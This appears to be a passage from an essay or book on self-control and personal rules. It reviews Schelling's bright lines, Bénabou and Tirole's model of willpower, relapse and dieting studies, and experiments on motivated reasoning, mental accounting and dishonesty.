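Suppose the self-torturer decides to stop at 300. The number is exact, and the dial shows when he has reached it. But once he is there, 301 seems just as good a place to stop, and it would earn him another $10,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine someone who plans to stop at 25, changes her mind, stops at 26 and is content. They ask what grounds anyone would have for calling her irrational. If there are none, there may also be none for calling her irrational if she goes on to 27.

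His limit is precise, but nothing distinguishes it from its neighbors. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of distinctness in *The Strategy of Conflict*, where he asked how people settle on the same choice when they cannot talk. Schelling (1980) called such choices focal points. A couple who lose each other in a department store may both go to the lost and found, because each expects the other to think of it. If the store has several, thinking of it no longer tells them where to go. In one of his informal tests, people had to pick a meeting place on a map that had one house and many crossroads. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones.

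He found the same pattern when the players had conflicting interests. He asked people to imagine commanding one of two armies, each of which wanted as much land as possible without a battle, and to draw the line their troops would occupy. Most drew it along the river, and the 15 who did not drew 14 different lines.

Schelling argued that a unique line still matters when the two sides can talk. A negotiator who has demanded 60 percent can come down to 50 and hold there, though her only argument may be that no other stopping point is as obvious. If she comes down to 49, the other side will expect her to keep conceding, because there is no more reason to stop at 49 than at 48. Schelling similarly explained why poison gas was not used in the fighting in the Second World War. Governments could have considered many limits, such as using gas only against soldiers or only in defense, and some might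 have been fairer to one side or the other. But "no gas" was the only limit that each side could expect the other to recognize without discussion.

Ainslie extended the idea from two opponents to one person at different times. An alcoholic who has resolved to have no drinks has an obvious place to stop. If he has resolved to have two, on a long evening three will seem about as reasonable, and once he has had the third, he has no particular reason to expect to refuse a fourth. Although "two drinks" is as exact a limit as "no drinks", it is weaker because he can easily replace it with another number.

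A bright line is therefore a boundary that is both precise, meaning easy to apply, and unique, meaning hard to replace with an equally natural one nearby. Precision keeps a tempted person from misreading the case, which reduces w in the restaurant example, while uniqueness keeps her from moving the line. The self-torturer's 300 is precise but not unique. If a man stops work every day at nightfall, his boundary is unique because a day has only one nightfall, but it is imprecise, so he can argue with himself throughout twilight about whether night has fallen.

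In *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice*, Schelling (1984) advises people who want to control themselves to use bright lines and clear definitions, prefer qualitative limits to quantitative ones, and permit no exceptions.

Schelling's tests are better evidence for the theory of coordination than for the advice. He described his sample as unscientific, his players had no cravings to resist, and most of them could not communicate. But a drinker can leave himself a note saying "two", and his later self will understand it and wonder why the number should be two. He is more like a negotiator, who also knows exactly what the other side has proposed. That comparison is plausible, but it relies on Schelling's reading of real bargains, and the tests do little to support it.

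### Changing the kind instead of the amount

People can still get around a bright-line rule by deciding that it doesn't cover their case. A man who has resolved not to drink cannot easily argue that one drink is close enough to none, but he can pour himself a brandy for his cold and call it medicine. He has reclassified the case by kind, whereas the woman with the restaurant bills did so by amount.

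By the late 1950s engineers had made nuclear weapons small enough for the battlefield, and some strategists argued that such a weapon was just another form of artillery. Schelling largely accepted the technical point but rejected the conclusion. He thought the line between nuclear and other weapons held because each side expected the other to observe it, whatever the physical differences, so a government could weaken the line without firing anything. He suggested, for instance, that a program of digging canals and harbors with nuclear explosives might help make the weapons seem ordinary.

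Reclassifying by kind can do a lot of damage quickly. When w is 10, the woman who judges each month against the last needs eight months to move her boundary from 100 to 180. If she decides that an 80 dinner with a colleague was work, she can spend 180 this month and record only 100. The exemption also sets no upper limit, because a dinner with a colleague can count as work whatever its price.

Even when a rule sets a precise amount, people can argue for an exception by disputing another word in the rule, and most rules have a vague word. "No drinks" sets the amount at zero, but it leaves open whether rum cake or cough medicine counts as a drink.

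The wedding guest poses a harder problem for the thesis, because his rule against alcohol was clear and champagne is plainly alcohol. A rule doesn't have to be vague for someone to rationalize an exception to it. One could answer that his rule was vague about its unwritten exceptions. Almost every rule seems to have some, such as the groom's sip of wine, and it is rarely clear how far they extend. But counting this as vagueness makes the thesis much less informative, because almost every rule is vague in this way, however carefully worded.

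Vague rules are easier to escape than clear ones, though people escape clear ones too. The guest needed a story about toasts to excuse his drink. He could have guarded against it by writing "including toasts" into the rule in January, or tested it by telling a friend and seeing how it sounded. The drinker who promised himself moderation needs no story, so he has nothing to rule out in advance or test on a friend. Schelling's advice to permit no exceptions would rule out both the story and the third glass, but the guest would also have to refuse a sip to toast the groom.

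### Stopping just short of the line

Precise lines also encourage people to go right up to them. A person who may spend 100 can plan to spend 99, and a person who may not drink before six can plan to start just after. Schelling noted that the United States gave the French a great deal of equipment for their war in Indochina but no troops. Withholding troops made the United States appear much less involved, even though an economist could have argued that equipment and soldiers are substitutes and that the distinction made little difference to the war.

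Going right up to a line doesn't break the rule, and it does no harm if the line is in the right place. The woman who wanted to keep her spending to 100 has succeeded if she spends 99. Going up to the line becomes a problem when the line is a rough stand-in for something else. If the man's real concern is how much he drinks in an evening, a rule against starting before six o'clock doesn't limit how much he drinks after that.

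But vague rules can also make people stay further from a boundary. A driver whom the police can stop for going at an "unreasonable" speed doesn't know how fast she can go, so she will probably leave a margin if the fine is heavy. In the model, a cautious person facing a limit of 100 and doubtful readings of up to 10 might keep her strict total well below 100.

Whether a vague boundary encourages caution or invites exceptions depends largely on who decides the doubtful cases. A driver leaves a margin because a police officer or a court will decide, and neither benefits from her getting home early. A drinker decides his own doubtful cases, as does a company that judges whether its AI model has crossed a capability threshold. People who judge their own cases treat uncertainty about the boundary as a reason for caution only if they already want to be cautious.

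## What an exception teaches the person who makes it

The woman choosing between 60 and 100 gained by exempting herself as long as her later restraint was likely enough to survive. But it is not obvious why an exception should put that restraint at risk. One glass of champagne in June leaves nothing in a man's body that would make him drink in August. Ainslie's answer is that the man uses what he did in June to predict what he will do in August. Yet a person who knew his own mind could make that prediction without remembering June. Bénabou and Tirole concluded that he must be unsure of his own willpower and must learn about it from what he does, and they built a model on that idea in *Willpower and Personal Rules*.

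### Inferring willpower from past behavior

The model covers two days, say a Saturday and a Sunday for a woman trying to quit smoking. Each morning she decides whether to try at all. If she doesn't, she gets an immediate pleasure worth a. If she does, a craving arrives in the afternoon and she either holds out or gives in. Holding out causes her discomfort c and later brings a benefit B. Giving in causes no discomfort and brings a smaller benefit b. Bénabou and Tirole focus on the case where b is larger than a, so that half a day without cigarettes is better than not trying.

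Her strength of will is β, a number no greater than 1. During the craving, a discomfort of c feels like c / β, so a weaker will makes it feel worse. If only one day mattered, she would hold out whenever c / β was less than B − b. By assumption, a strong-willed person meets this condition and a weak-willed person does not.

On Saturday morning she doesn't know which she is. She finds out when the craving comes, but by Sunday morning she can no longer recall how it felt. The model depends on this forgetting, because if she remembered the craving exactly, she would learn nothing more from her behavior. Bénabou and Tirole cite evidence that people remember such states badly. For example, patients who rate their pain from moment to moment during a medical procedure give a systematically different account of it afterward. She is more likely to remember whether she smoked, so she infers from that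 which she is.

A strong person holds out anyway. A weak one holds out on Saturday if

c / β − (B − b) ≤ δλ(b − a)

The left side is how much worse, on balance, resisting feels to her at the time than giving in. On the right, λ is the chance that on Sunday she will remember a lapse, and δ is the ordinary discount on anything a day away. The difference b − a is what she loses if remembering a lapse stops her from trying on Sunday. This form of the condition applies to someone confident enough to try again if she remembers no lapse.

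For example, let a be 6, b 8, B 12 and c 2, with no ordinary discounting. The craving feels like 3 to a strong person, who will endure it to gain 4, and like 5 to a weak person, who won't endure it for that gain alone. On Sunday morning, a separate temptation makes the 6 from not trying feel like 9. If she remembers smoking on Saturday, she will conclude that she is weak, expect only 8 from trying, and give up. Seen from Saturday, giving up on Sunday would leave her 2 worse off, while resisting the craving would leave her only 1 worse off, so even a weak person resists. A weak person who expected to forget her lapses more than half the time would smoke.

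She also needs some confidence to begin with. With these numbers, she will try on Sunday only if she thinks she has at least an even chance of being strong. Suppose she starts at 40 percent and always remembers her lapses. If weak people always held out, she would learn nothing from a clean Saturday and would stay at 40. In equilibrium, where her behavior and beliefs are consistent with each other, a weak person in her position holds out two times in three, which is just rare enough for a clean day to raise her confidence to 50 percent. A weak person who starts at 20 percent holds out one time in four. If strict parents forced her through Saturday, she would learn nothing about herself and would not try on Sunday.

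### Weakness or a hard day

A person who has given in can ask whether she is weak or the day was unusually bad. To model such excuses, Bénabou and Tirole let the craving vary. Suppose one afternoon in ten is hard, with c at 5 instead of 2. On those afternoons, a strong person feels a craving of 7.5 and would also smoke if only that day mattered, while a weak person feels 12.5 and always smokes. This leaves four simple patterns. Bénabou and Tirole call the third one the "bright line" rule because it allows no excuses.

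| Rule | Strong, ordinary day | Strong, hard day | Weak, ordinary day | Weak, hard day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Holds out | Gives in | Gives in | Gives in |
| Flexible | Holds out | Gives in | Holds out | Gives in |
| No excuses | Holds out | Holds out | Holds out | Gives in |
| Compulsive | Holds out | Holds out | Gives in | Gives in |

A woman is 70 percent sure that she is strong, and she can always tell afterward whether a day was hard. If she believes that strong people give in on hard days, she learns nothing about herself by smoking on one. She stays at 70 percent, above the 56 percent she now needs to try on Sunday, so she can safely follow the flexible rule of giving in on hard days.

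If she believes instead that strong people hold out even on hard days, she will take the same cigarette as a sign that she is weak, and she won't try on Sunday. If she is actually strong, not trying would lose her 3.8. She therefore endures a craving of 7.5, because holding out brings her 4 from Saturday and saves 3.8 on Sunday, a total of 7.8. Only weak people then give in on hard days, so the harsher belief also turns out to be correct.

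Both patterns are equilibria with the same cravings and memory, but she interprets a lapse differently in each. The flexible rule would suit her better whether she is strong or weak, though she can't adopt it just by announcing it if she will still interpret her next lapse harshly.

She may also be unable to tell afterward whether a day was hard or ordinary. Let ν be the chance that she later recognizes an ordinary day as ordinary. Under the flexible rule, a weak person who smokes on an ordinary Saturday loses the 2 only if she later recognizes the day as ordinary, so her expected loss is 2ν. She still loses 1 by holding out, so she holds out only if ν is at least one half. If ν is lower, she smokes on ordinary days and uses the excuse that the day was hard.

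Once she can do that, a lapse looks suspicious even when the day really was hard. If weak people always gave in and strong people did so only on hard days, one uncheckable lapse would cut her confidence that she is strong from 70 percent to 19 percent. A strong person then has a reason to hold out even on hard days, to avoid the suspicion. Bénabou and Tirole show that when nobody can check an excuse, people can't keep to the flexible rule. They smoke on ordinary days, endure hard days needlessly, or do some of both. Great confidence can make matters worse, because someone who starts above 93 percent can still trust herself after an uncheckable lapse. If she is in fact weak, she may have nothing to restrain her.

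### Rules that become compulsive

A woman who starts out 40 percent confident that she is strong gains nothing by forgiving herself. Even if she fully accepts that Saturday was hard, her confidence stays at 40 percent and she won't try on Sunday. But if she is strong, she can prove it by holding out on the hard day, which no weak person would do. She then suffers a real discomfort of 5 for a benefit of 4. Even viewed calmly, that is a loss, and she accepts it only because she expects to doubt herself tomorrow.

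Bénabou and Tirole think rules become compulsive when someone is so afraid of finding out she is weak that she treats minor occasions as tests. Their examples are the miser, the workaholic and the person with anorexia, though they tested the model on none of them. Under the fully compulsive rule, weak people don't restrain themselves at all, so the strictness hurts strong people without helping weak ones. Excuses that can't be checked make this worse, because strong people then have more suspicion to dispel. The model therefore predicts that such excuses will loosen the rules of weak-willed people and tighten those of strong-willed people.

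Some people seem to find their own rules too strict. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments by Kivetz and Simonson, who asked people to choose in advance which prize they would take if they won a lottery. About a quarter chose a treat such as a massage or a gourmet meal over cash worth as much or more. When the alternative to cash was credit toward grocery bills, 92 percent took the cash. Those who chose the treat said they would otherwise have spent the money on something like rent. They were guarding against their own thrift, but the experiments don't show that a fear of seeming weak had made them thrifty.

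### The price of an accepted excuse

In the example, an accepted excuse saves a weak person 2 after a lapse, because she is still willing to try again on Sunday. Before the lapse, only the prospect of losing that 2 kept her from smoking. If she can count on the excuse, she loses nothing by smoking the next cigarette. She can have both the protection and the restraint only if she accepts excuses on hard days and sees through them often enough on ordinary ones.

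A rationalized exception goes further than an excuse because it lowers λ, the chance that a person will remember a lapse as a lapse. The wedding guest faces no penalty for the glass in June and can expect none for another in August.

Bénabou and Tirole suggest some defenses. One is a rule never to look for excuses. This rule can enforce itself, because a person who remembers spending the evening looking for a justification can infer that she didn't have a good one. Another is to keep a diary. Someone who followed her rule is glad to record it, so a blank page comes to indicate a lapse, as long as faking an entry takes enough effort.

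Treating a lapse as the start of a relapse also has a drawback. Some former smokers interviewed for *Vaping as an alternative to smoking relapse following brief lapse* recalled earlier lapses that had ended in full relapse, and this memory helped them abstain. One expected to go "straight back into it" if she smoked again. That belief gives her a good reason to refuse the first cigarette, but little reason to refuse the second once she has smoked the first. Bénabou and Tirole cite the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues, who argued that "Just Say No" campaigns often backfire for this reason.

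### Smokers after a lapse

The most direct evidence for precedent, Kirby and Guastello's experiment, is weak. In the money version, 33 percent of students switched to the patient option when they knew that more choices would follow. Adding the suggestion of a precedent raised this to 46 percent, but the sample was small enough that the increase could have been due to chance. Even a clear result would not show why people chose to wait. Brown (2008), in *Investigating Psychology-Influenced Economic Models in Lab, Field, and Theory*, modeled people for whom giving in makes the next temptation stronger. They too may resist now to avoid stronger temptation later, without learning anything about themselves.

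In 1985 the psychologists Alan Marlatt and Judith Gordon described the abstinence violation effect, in which a person who lapses for the first time blames herself, loses confidence and feels bad, and so becomes more likely to lapse again. *Relapse Prevention*, an overview of Marlatt's theory, explains that a drinker who decides "I have no willpower" is more likely to abandon abstinence than one who blames a failure to cope with a particular situation. People may also drink to escape guilt about the lapse. The loss of confidence resembles Bénabou and Tirole's mechanism, while drinking to escape guilt is closer to discouragement and doesn't require people to infer anything about their willpower.

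People do react this way to a lapse. In *The Abstinence Violation Effect Following Smoking Lapses and Temptations* (1997), Shiffman, Hickcox and colleagues had 105 people who had recently lapsed record their feelings on palmtop computers within minutes of smoking. The participants felt worse, guiltier and less confident than before. But the amount of confidence they lost did not depend on what they blamed for the lapse, although the theory gives blame a central role. Resisting a temptation did not raise people's confidence either, though the model predicts that it should unless weak-willed people always resist too.

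In *Relapse Dynamics During Smoking Cessation*, Kirchner (2008) followed 203 smokers through successive lapses to see whether their reactions to each lapse predicted the next one. Reactions to the first lapse did not predict who would eventually relapse. However, smokers who felt more confident after the first lapse moved more slowly from each lapse to the next, and the rate was about 7 percent lower for each extra unit of confidence. Contrary to Marlatt's theory, people who blamed themselves more after later lapses took slightly longer to lapse again. So did people whose guilt grew from one lapse to the next, while those whose mood worsened lapsed again sooner.

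The result for confidence fits the idea that self-trust helps people show restraint later, and *Relapse prevention for addictive behaviors*, a review, describes similar findings from other real-time studies. But these are correlations, and a smoker may lack confidence because she correctly senses that she is about to relapse. The results for guilt and self-blame fit less well with the view that an excuse helps. If anything, smokers who held themselves responsible did slightly better.

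Nicotine is also a plausible cause of relapse after a lapse. *Lapse-induced Surges in Craving Influence Relapse in Adult Smokers* (2011) describes an experiment with 63 smokers who had gone 48 hours without a cigarette. The researchers randomly assigned them either to smoke two cigarettes of their favorite brand or to wait half an hour without smoking. They found that surges in craving after the lapse influenced relapse. Those who smoked did so because the experimenters told them to, so their lapse was not evidence about their willpower. According to *Neuroadaptation in Nicotine Addiction*, a single cigarette first suppresses craving and then brings it back nearly as strong as when the smoker first quit. These findings fit a model like Brown's, in which giving in strengthens the next temptation, better than a model of self-knowledge.

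### Dieters and milkshakes

Dieters in the laboratory also gave up after a lapse, even though food lacks nicotine's drug effects. In a 1975 experiment, Peter Herman and Deborah Mack gave participants zero, one or two milkshakes, then had them taste three flavors of ice cream and eat as much as they liked. Non-dieters ate less ice cream after a milkshake, but restrained eaters, who chronically try to limit what they eat, ate more. Herman and his colleague Janet Polivy named this the "what the hell" effect, because the dieters seemed to reason that they had already broken their diet and might as well enjoy themselves.

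Many laboratories have replicated the result, though *Do restrained eaters show increased BMI, food craving and disinhibited eating?* notes that others failed to. In *Overeating in Restrained and Unrestrained Eaters*, Polivy and Herman (2020) review variations of the experiment. When researchers matched the calories in the first food, dieters overate afterward only if they regarded that food as forbidden. They also ate more when they merely expected to have to eat something forbidden later. But both dieters and non-dieters ate very little after a double-sized milkshake, so fullness could still stop them.

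These experiments fit the precedent account badly. The dieters drank the milkshake because an experimenter asked them to, which tells them almost nothing about their willpower, and those who only expected forbidden food had not lapsed at all. Guilt doesn't seem necessary either. Polivy and Herman describe a study in which dieters ate more afterward if they thought they had received a larger portion than others, even though they were happier than those who thought they had received a smaller one.

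A simpler explanation is that many dieters judge their diets one day at a time. Once they have spoiled a day, or expect to, further restraint seems pointless, and they can start again tomorrow. This is close to a rationalized exception, since the dieter has decided that the rest of the day falls outside the diet. She can do this only if she does not expect today's eating to set a precedent for tomorrow's.

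It is less clear that people behave this way at home. In *Consumption After a Diet Violation*, Tomiyama, Moskovich and colleagues (2009) asked female students to report every hour for two days whether they had eaten and whether they had broken their diet. The 118 students who answered often enough reported 567 violations. They were no more likely to eat in the hour after a violation than at other times, even if they scored high on restraint.

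In a second study, 84 women recorded everything they ate for eight days. On the seventh day, 50 of them drank a milkshake in what they thought was an unrelated experiment. They consumed an average of 1,410 calories that day, compared with 1,400 for the women who had no milkshake and 1,497 on their own other days. Tomiyama and colleagues concluded that dieters make up for a violation later in the day. However, the comparison between the two groups could reliably detect only a medium to large effect, and women could take part with only a middling score on dietary restraint. Polivy and Herman say that other studies have confirmed many of their laboratory effects in daily life.

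Keeping a food record may itself have helped the women in both studies. Tomiyama and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the hourly reports. Bénabou and Tirole's model also predicts such an effect, because people who write down what they eat are less able to forget a lapse. Dieters who keep no record might still overeat after a lapse.

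## Experiments on bending a category to fit a wish

The wedding guest may have wanted the champagne first and thought of the distinction about toasts afterward, or he might have found the distinction sensible anyway. We can't tell which from one incident, but experimenters can compare groups. They show everyone the same case but give only some of them a reason to want a particular answer. If the two groups classify the case differently, the wish probably caused the difference.

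### Finding a case for the conclusion

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a wish for a certain conclusion shapes how a person seeks and weighs evidence. Psychologists had long supposed that people believe what suits them, but in the 1970s critics pointed out that the supporting experiments could be explained without such wishes. A student who predicts that she will pass her exams may be flattering herself, or she may be reasonably inferring it from years of passing. The psychologist Ziva Kunda responded in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) by setting out how a wish could influence beliefs through ordinary thinking.

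Kunda argues that a person who wants to reach a conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. She searches her memory for facts and rules that support it, and may combine them into a new theory. A student who wants to believe she will do well in exams, for example, remembers her good grades more readily than her bad ones, and it occurs to her that stubborn people like herself do well. Her memories may all be accurate, and she feels objective because she doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind.

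Because people need a case for what they want to believe, they believe it "only to the extent that reason permits", in Kunda's words, and they often have to accept conclusions they dislike. The wedding guest could argue that toasts were an exception, but he did not tell himself that champagne contains no alcohol, because he could not have made a case for that.

If Kunda is right, ambiguity should widen the room for bias, as the argument about vague boundaries assumed.

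Kunda also reviewed experiments on people who had a reason to be accurate and no preferred answer. In a simulated murder trial studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, participants who knew before hearing the evidence that they would have to justify their verdicts relied less on the evidence they heard first. Telling participants afterward did not help. In another of Tetlock's experiments, people who expected to justify their predictions thought harder but did worse, because they gave weight to irrelevant details. A dieter who wants an exception is in a harder position than the trial participants, who did not prefer either verdict. The results therefore don't show that promising in advance to explain her exceptions to a friend would help her.

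### Making the doubt larger

Suppose a manager has to rate two applicants, one of whom is a friend. The psychologist Christopher Hsee calls the friendship an unjustifiable factor, because the manager wants to consider it but knows she shouldn't. The applicants' skill is a justifiable factor. If both took a test and the friend scored 78 to the stranger's 82, the manager has little room to favor her friend. If she knows only that the friend would score between 70 and 86, she can settle on 84 without feeling that she has cheated. Hsee calls this slack elasticity.

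To test the idea, an experimenter has to vary the slack as well as the wish, because people may favor their friends even when there is no slack. In an invented example, if friendship raised a rating by 8 points when the score was a range and by 3 points when it was exact, the slack would account for the extra 5. Hsee (1996), in *Elastic Justification*, found an effect of this kind in two studies set in different contexts, following a 1995 paper that made the same argument about choices. The results suggested that participants were justifying their judgments to themselves, which matters here because a person who applies her own rule has no one else to justify her judgments to.

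Hsee and Maurice Schweitzer extended this in 2002 to people reporting something that only they knew, and knew imprecisely. Across four experiments, people stretched the truth further when their private information was vaguer. The incentives for misreporting stayed the same, so people motivated only by gain would have stretched vague and exact figures equally. The participants apparently wanted a number they could defend. In a statistical analysis, their own ratings of a report's justifiability accounted for the link between vagueness and stretching, but this is the weakest evidence, because people who have already stretched a figure have a motive to call it justifiable.

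Emily Haisley and Roberto Weber found something similar in 2010. Participants could take an option that was better for themselves but left another person with a lottery ticket. They took it more often when the ticket's odds were unknown, although people usually dislike unknown odds on their own tickets. They also made generous estimates of what a ticket with unknown odds was worth.

The researchers in all of these experiments decided how vague the information would be, whereas Thaler and colleagues (2025) let the participants decide. In their first study, members of the public told other people how probable an abstract event was, using either a number or ordinary words. In the second, academic researchers described findings from research papers to policymakers. An incentive to persuade made both groups choose words over numbers 25 to 29 percentage points more often. They slanted their words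 more than their numbers, and their audiences were persuaded.

Thaler and colleagues conclude that imprecise language gave the experts an excuse. Some of them may have known they were slanting, so this is not clear evidence of self-deception. But people may also word their own rules vaguely to leave themselves an excuse. The drinker who resolved in January to "drink moderately" chose that wording himself, and he may have chosen it partly because he already wanted leeway for June.

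### Changing what the rule asks for

People can also change the standard rather than the facts. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen showed this with hiring in 2005. In one of their three experiments, participants considered an applicant for police chief who was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little street experience. The applicant was a man for some participants and a woman for others.

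Participants adjusted what they thought the job required, rather than crediting the man with more education or street sense than a woman with the same file. They considered education more important for a police chief when the man was the educated candidate than when the woman was. Participants could each defend their own standard, because a town can sensibly want either an educated chief or a streetwise one. The bias was visible only when the groups were compared. In another experiment, where the job was a professorship in women's studies, participants shifted the standard in favor of women.

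This is the closest laboratory parallel to the wedding guest. He saw the champagne accurately but revised his idea of what the January rule had been for, much as the participants revised their idea of what a police chief was for. Their motives differed, however, since the participants gained nothing from the appointment and may have felt only that a man looked right for the job.

When Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared. This is good evidence that shifting standards caused the biased choices rather than just justifying them afterward. The committed standards also held, at least for the length of an experimental session, while the one the guest had set five months earlier did not. Participants who have just ranked education above experience have little chance to forget what they meant, and the file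 in front of them is exactly the kind the criteria were written for.

### Dinner as food or as entertainment

Household budgets are personal rules that sort spending into categories. People set aside separate sums for, say, food and entertainment, and tend to act as if money for one could not pay for the other. Economists call this mental accounting, and it restrains spending only if people categorize each purchase honestly.

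*The Exception Is the Rule* (Sussman and Alter, 2012) describes an experiment in which the marketing professors Amar Cheema and Dilip Soman offered participants dinner with friends at a restaurant with live music. Participants were more likely to classify the dinner as food if they had money left in their food account and none for entertainment, and as entertainment if the reverse was true. The dinner, price and music were the same in both cases. Both labels were accurate, so neither classification required participants to believe anything false.

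Such a result shows how many people the wish swayed, but not which ones. Suppose 60 people in 100 classify the dinner as entertainment when that suits them, and 40 in 100 do so when nothing depends on the answer. Then the wish accounts for about 20 of the 60. The other 40 would have given the same answer anyway. An observer can't tell which people belong to which group, and the people themselves may not be able to either.

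Cheema described the general pattern in an interview for WashU's *How people trick themselves into overspending* (2005). Someone who has overspent on food says, "This isn't a food expense; it's an entertainment/social expense!" Someone who has overspent on entertainment says the opposite. He thought clearer categories would make spending easier to control, and that people are less flexible when they have to account for the money to someone else, such as a spouse. Both suggestions fit the experiment, in which people shifted spending at a restaurant with music between food and entertainment.

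### Exceptions without a motive

Abigail Sussman and Adam Alter looked at purchases that people see as one-offs, such as a new television or a celebration dinner. In their first study, students predicted how much they would spend on ordinary and exceptional purchases over the coming week, then reported a week later what they had spent. On average, they expected to spend $83 on ordinary purchases and reported $81, but they expected to spend $39 on exceptional purchases and reported $70. Only 64 of the original 287 students completed both surveys, and they reported their spending from memory, but it isn't obvious why either problem would distort the figures for only one kind of purchase.

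The second study resembles a test of bundling. Some participants stated the most they would pay for four items presented one after another, while others saw all four on a single page. The exceptional items included champagne and an apple at an orchard, and their ordinary counterparts were wine and an apple at the supermarket. People offered about half a standard deviation more for exceptional items when they saw them one at a time, but presentation made no difference for ordinary items. This shows only that people were inconsistent, though Sussman and Alter call it overspending. The higher price could be the right one for a tenth wedding anniversary. But people who spend more whenever they forget about the next special occasion are making the same error as the smoker who never sees hard days as part of a series.

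One possible explanation, based on motivated reasoning, is that people decide the champagne is special because they want it. Sussman and Alter tested whether the narrow categories would appear without any such wish. They gave 132 students thirty cards, each naming a product, and asked them to sort the cards into groups, with nothing to buy or justify. Students who had the exceptional products made 6.92 groups on average, compared with 5.65 for those who had the ordinary ones. In a follow-up, students sorting a mixed list found the exceptional items harder to classify and put very slightly more of them into categories of their own (2.82 items against 2.73).

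So some spending that looks like rationalizing may instead come from difficulty in categorizing an unusual occasion. People who find the occasion hard to place treat it as unique and spend more on it, whether or not they wanted an excuse to. Two further experiments support the link between seeing something as unusual and spending more on it. In one, people offered more for the same television after thinking about how often they bought "home electronics" than after thinking about how often they bought "items for your home". In the other, people who had struggled to list ten recent purchases from a category, and so presumably felt that such purchases were rare, offered more for an item in that category than people who had only had to list three.

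Sussman and Alter do not rule out that a wish adds to the effect, and the dinner experiment suggests that it can. In ordinary life, the effect of a wish is hard to separate from the effect of an occasion being unusual, because unusual occasions tend to be attractive too. But people also overspend on funerals, which are unusual and unwanted.

The researchers ended by testing a remedy. They asked 242 people to choose a watch for a friend's birthday, at prices from $15 to $75. Those who had first listed occasions in the past year when they gave presents chose watches costing $37 on average. Those who had instead listed friends with birthdays in a particular month, or trips for which they had bought tickets, chose watches averaging about $43 and $44 respectively. Recalling past presents thus lowered the price of the next one by around 15 percent, without anyone having to admit to a bias. But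 participants made only one, hypothetical choice, and a person who made the list before every birthday might soon stop noticing it.

### The roll that did not count

The experiments on dishonesty bear on reclassification because small changes in the situation seem to change how much people lie, though these changes don't make lying more profitable or safer. The experiments at first look like studies of open breach, because the participants know the rule and many of them break it.

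Shaul Shalvi and colleagues, in *Justified ethicality* (2011), had participants roll a die under a cup, where only they could see it, and paid them according to the number they reported. Some rolled three times, but only the first roll counted for money. The other two were supposedly for checking that the die was fair. If everyone reported honestly, the average would be 3.5 and about 17 percent would report a six. If everyone reported the best of three rolls, the average would be 4.96 and 42 percent would report a six. The reports from people who rolled three times resembled the best-of-three pattern, and participants who could see only one roll lied less.

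Participants could all have claimed a six whatever they rolled. Many apparently would not invent a six but would report one from the second or third roll, which did not count. They could truthfully say they had rolled a six, which is close to saying they had rolled it when it counted. Participants also judged a lie less unethical if the reported number had come up on a roll that did not count.

Because the cup hides each roll, researchers can only infer lying from the overall pattern of reports. Bassarak and colleagues (2017) pointed out another difficulty: participants had thrown the extra rolls as well as seen them. Throwing a six yourself might feel more like earning it than just seeing one. In a review, *Motivated Counterfactual Thinking and Moral Inconsistency*, Effron and colleagues (2024) suggest that events that nearly happened make good excuses because they take only imagination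 to produce, there are more of them than there are facts, and nobody can rerun history to disprove them. For example, no one can check a dieter's excuse that she would have eaten far more at any other party.

*The Dishonesty of Honest People* (Mazar, Amir and Ariely, 2008) proposes the best-known theory in this area, that people cheat enough to profit but little enough to keep thinking of themselves as honest. They can do this by paying no attention to moral standards, or by describing the act as something other than cheating, which the paper calls categorization malleability.

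In one experiment, students solved number puzzles for money. Those who had no chance to cheat solved 3.5 on average. Those who reported their own scores and were paid in cash claimed 6.2. A third group, who also reported their own scores but were paid in plastic tokens that they exchanged for cash a few seconds later, claimed 9.4. If the tokens were worth the same as the cash, the extra claims must come from how it felt to take them. People can think of a token as something other than money, just as they can think of office pens as something other than their employer's property.

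To test the first mechanism, the researchers asked some students to recall the Ten Commandments before the puzzles and others to recall ten books they had read. When they had the chance to cheat, students who had tried to recall the Commandments claimed an average of 1.45 fewer solutions than those who had recalled books. In 2018, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published a replication of this experiment by 25 laboratories, with 4,674 participants in the main analysis. This time, the Commandments group claimed 0.11 more solutions, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

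The moral reminder effect decisively failed to replicate. The laboratories did not repeat the experiment with tokens, so this failure is not direct evidence about reclassification. But both experiments come from the same paper and used the same puzzles, and because one large effect disappeared, readers have good reason to discount the other until someone repeats it on a similar scale. The dinner and police chief experiments are better evidence for categorization malleability because researchers recorded how participants classified something, whereas the students with the tokens were never asked what they thought the tokens were.

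### Not looking

A person can also protect a convenient classification by not checking the facts. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang studied this in 2007 by asking participants to choose payments for themselves and a stranger. In the plain version, a participant could take $6 and leave the stranger $1, or take $5 and give the stranger $5. About three-quarters chose the equal split.

In a second version, she still chose between $6 and $5 for herself, but she did not know which choice was better for the stranger. Half the time, the payments were as before. The other half, the stranger's amounts were swapped, so the $6 option was better for both of them. She could find out for free by clicking a button. About 44 percent of participants didn't click. Among those whose interests conflicted with the stranger's, fewer than four in ten chose the equal split.

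The original groups were small, but the result has held up in later experiments. Linh Vu and colleagues combined experiments of this design in a 2023 meta-analysis covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. They found that 40 percent of participants avoided easily available information, and that generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received the information.

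Some people who don't click may just be in a hurry. The meta-analysis offers a partial check on this, because people who chose to look were about seven points more generous than people who received the information automatically. We would expect this gap if less generous people were the ones declining to look, and it is hard to explain if people skipped the button at random. But ignorance may make fair people selfish by giving them an excuse, or people who never cared much may have been splitting the money equally only because they had no excuse not to, and the gap fits both explanations.

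Avoiding information differs from bending a category because the person who does not click makes no judgment about the case, but people often combine the two. A man who is allowed only wine labelled low-alcohol can classify a bottle generously, or he can pour from it without reading the label. Pouring without looking needs no argument, so Kunda's limit does not apply. A more precise rule would not help him unless it also required him to read the label.

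### Earning a treat

None of these participants was resisting anything like a craving, but research on treats comes closer. *Justification Effects on Consumer Choice of Hedonic and Utilitarian Goods* reports four experiments and field studies on things people buy for pleasure and things they buy for use. People tended to rate the pleasurable item higher when each appeared alone, and to choose the useful one when the two appeared together. Someone who wants a rich dessert has to justify it to herself when a lighter one is offered beside it, but not when it is offered alone.

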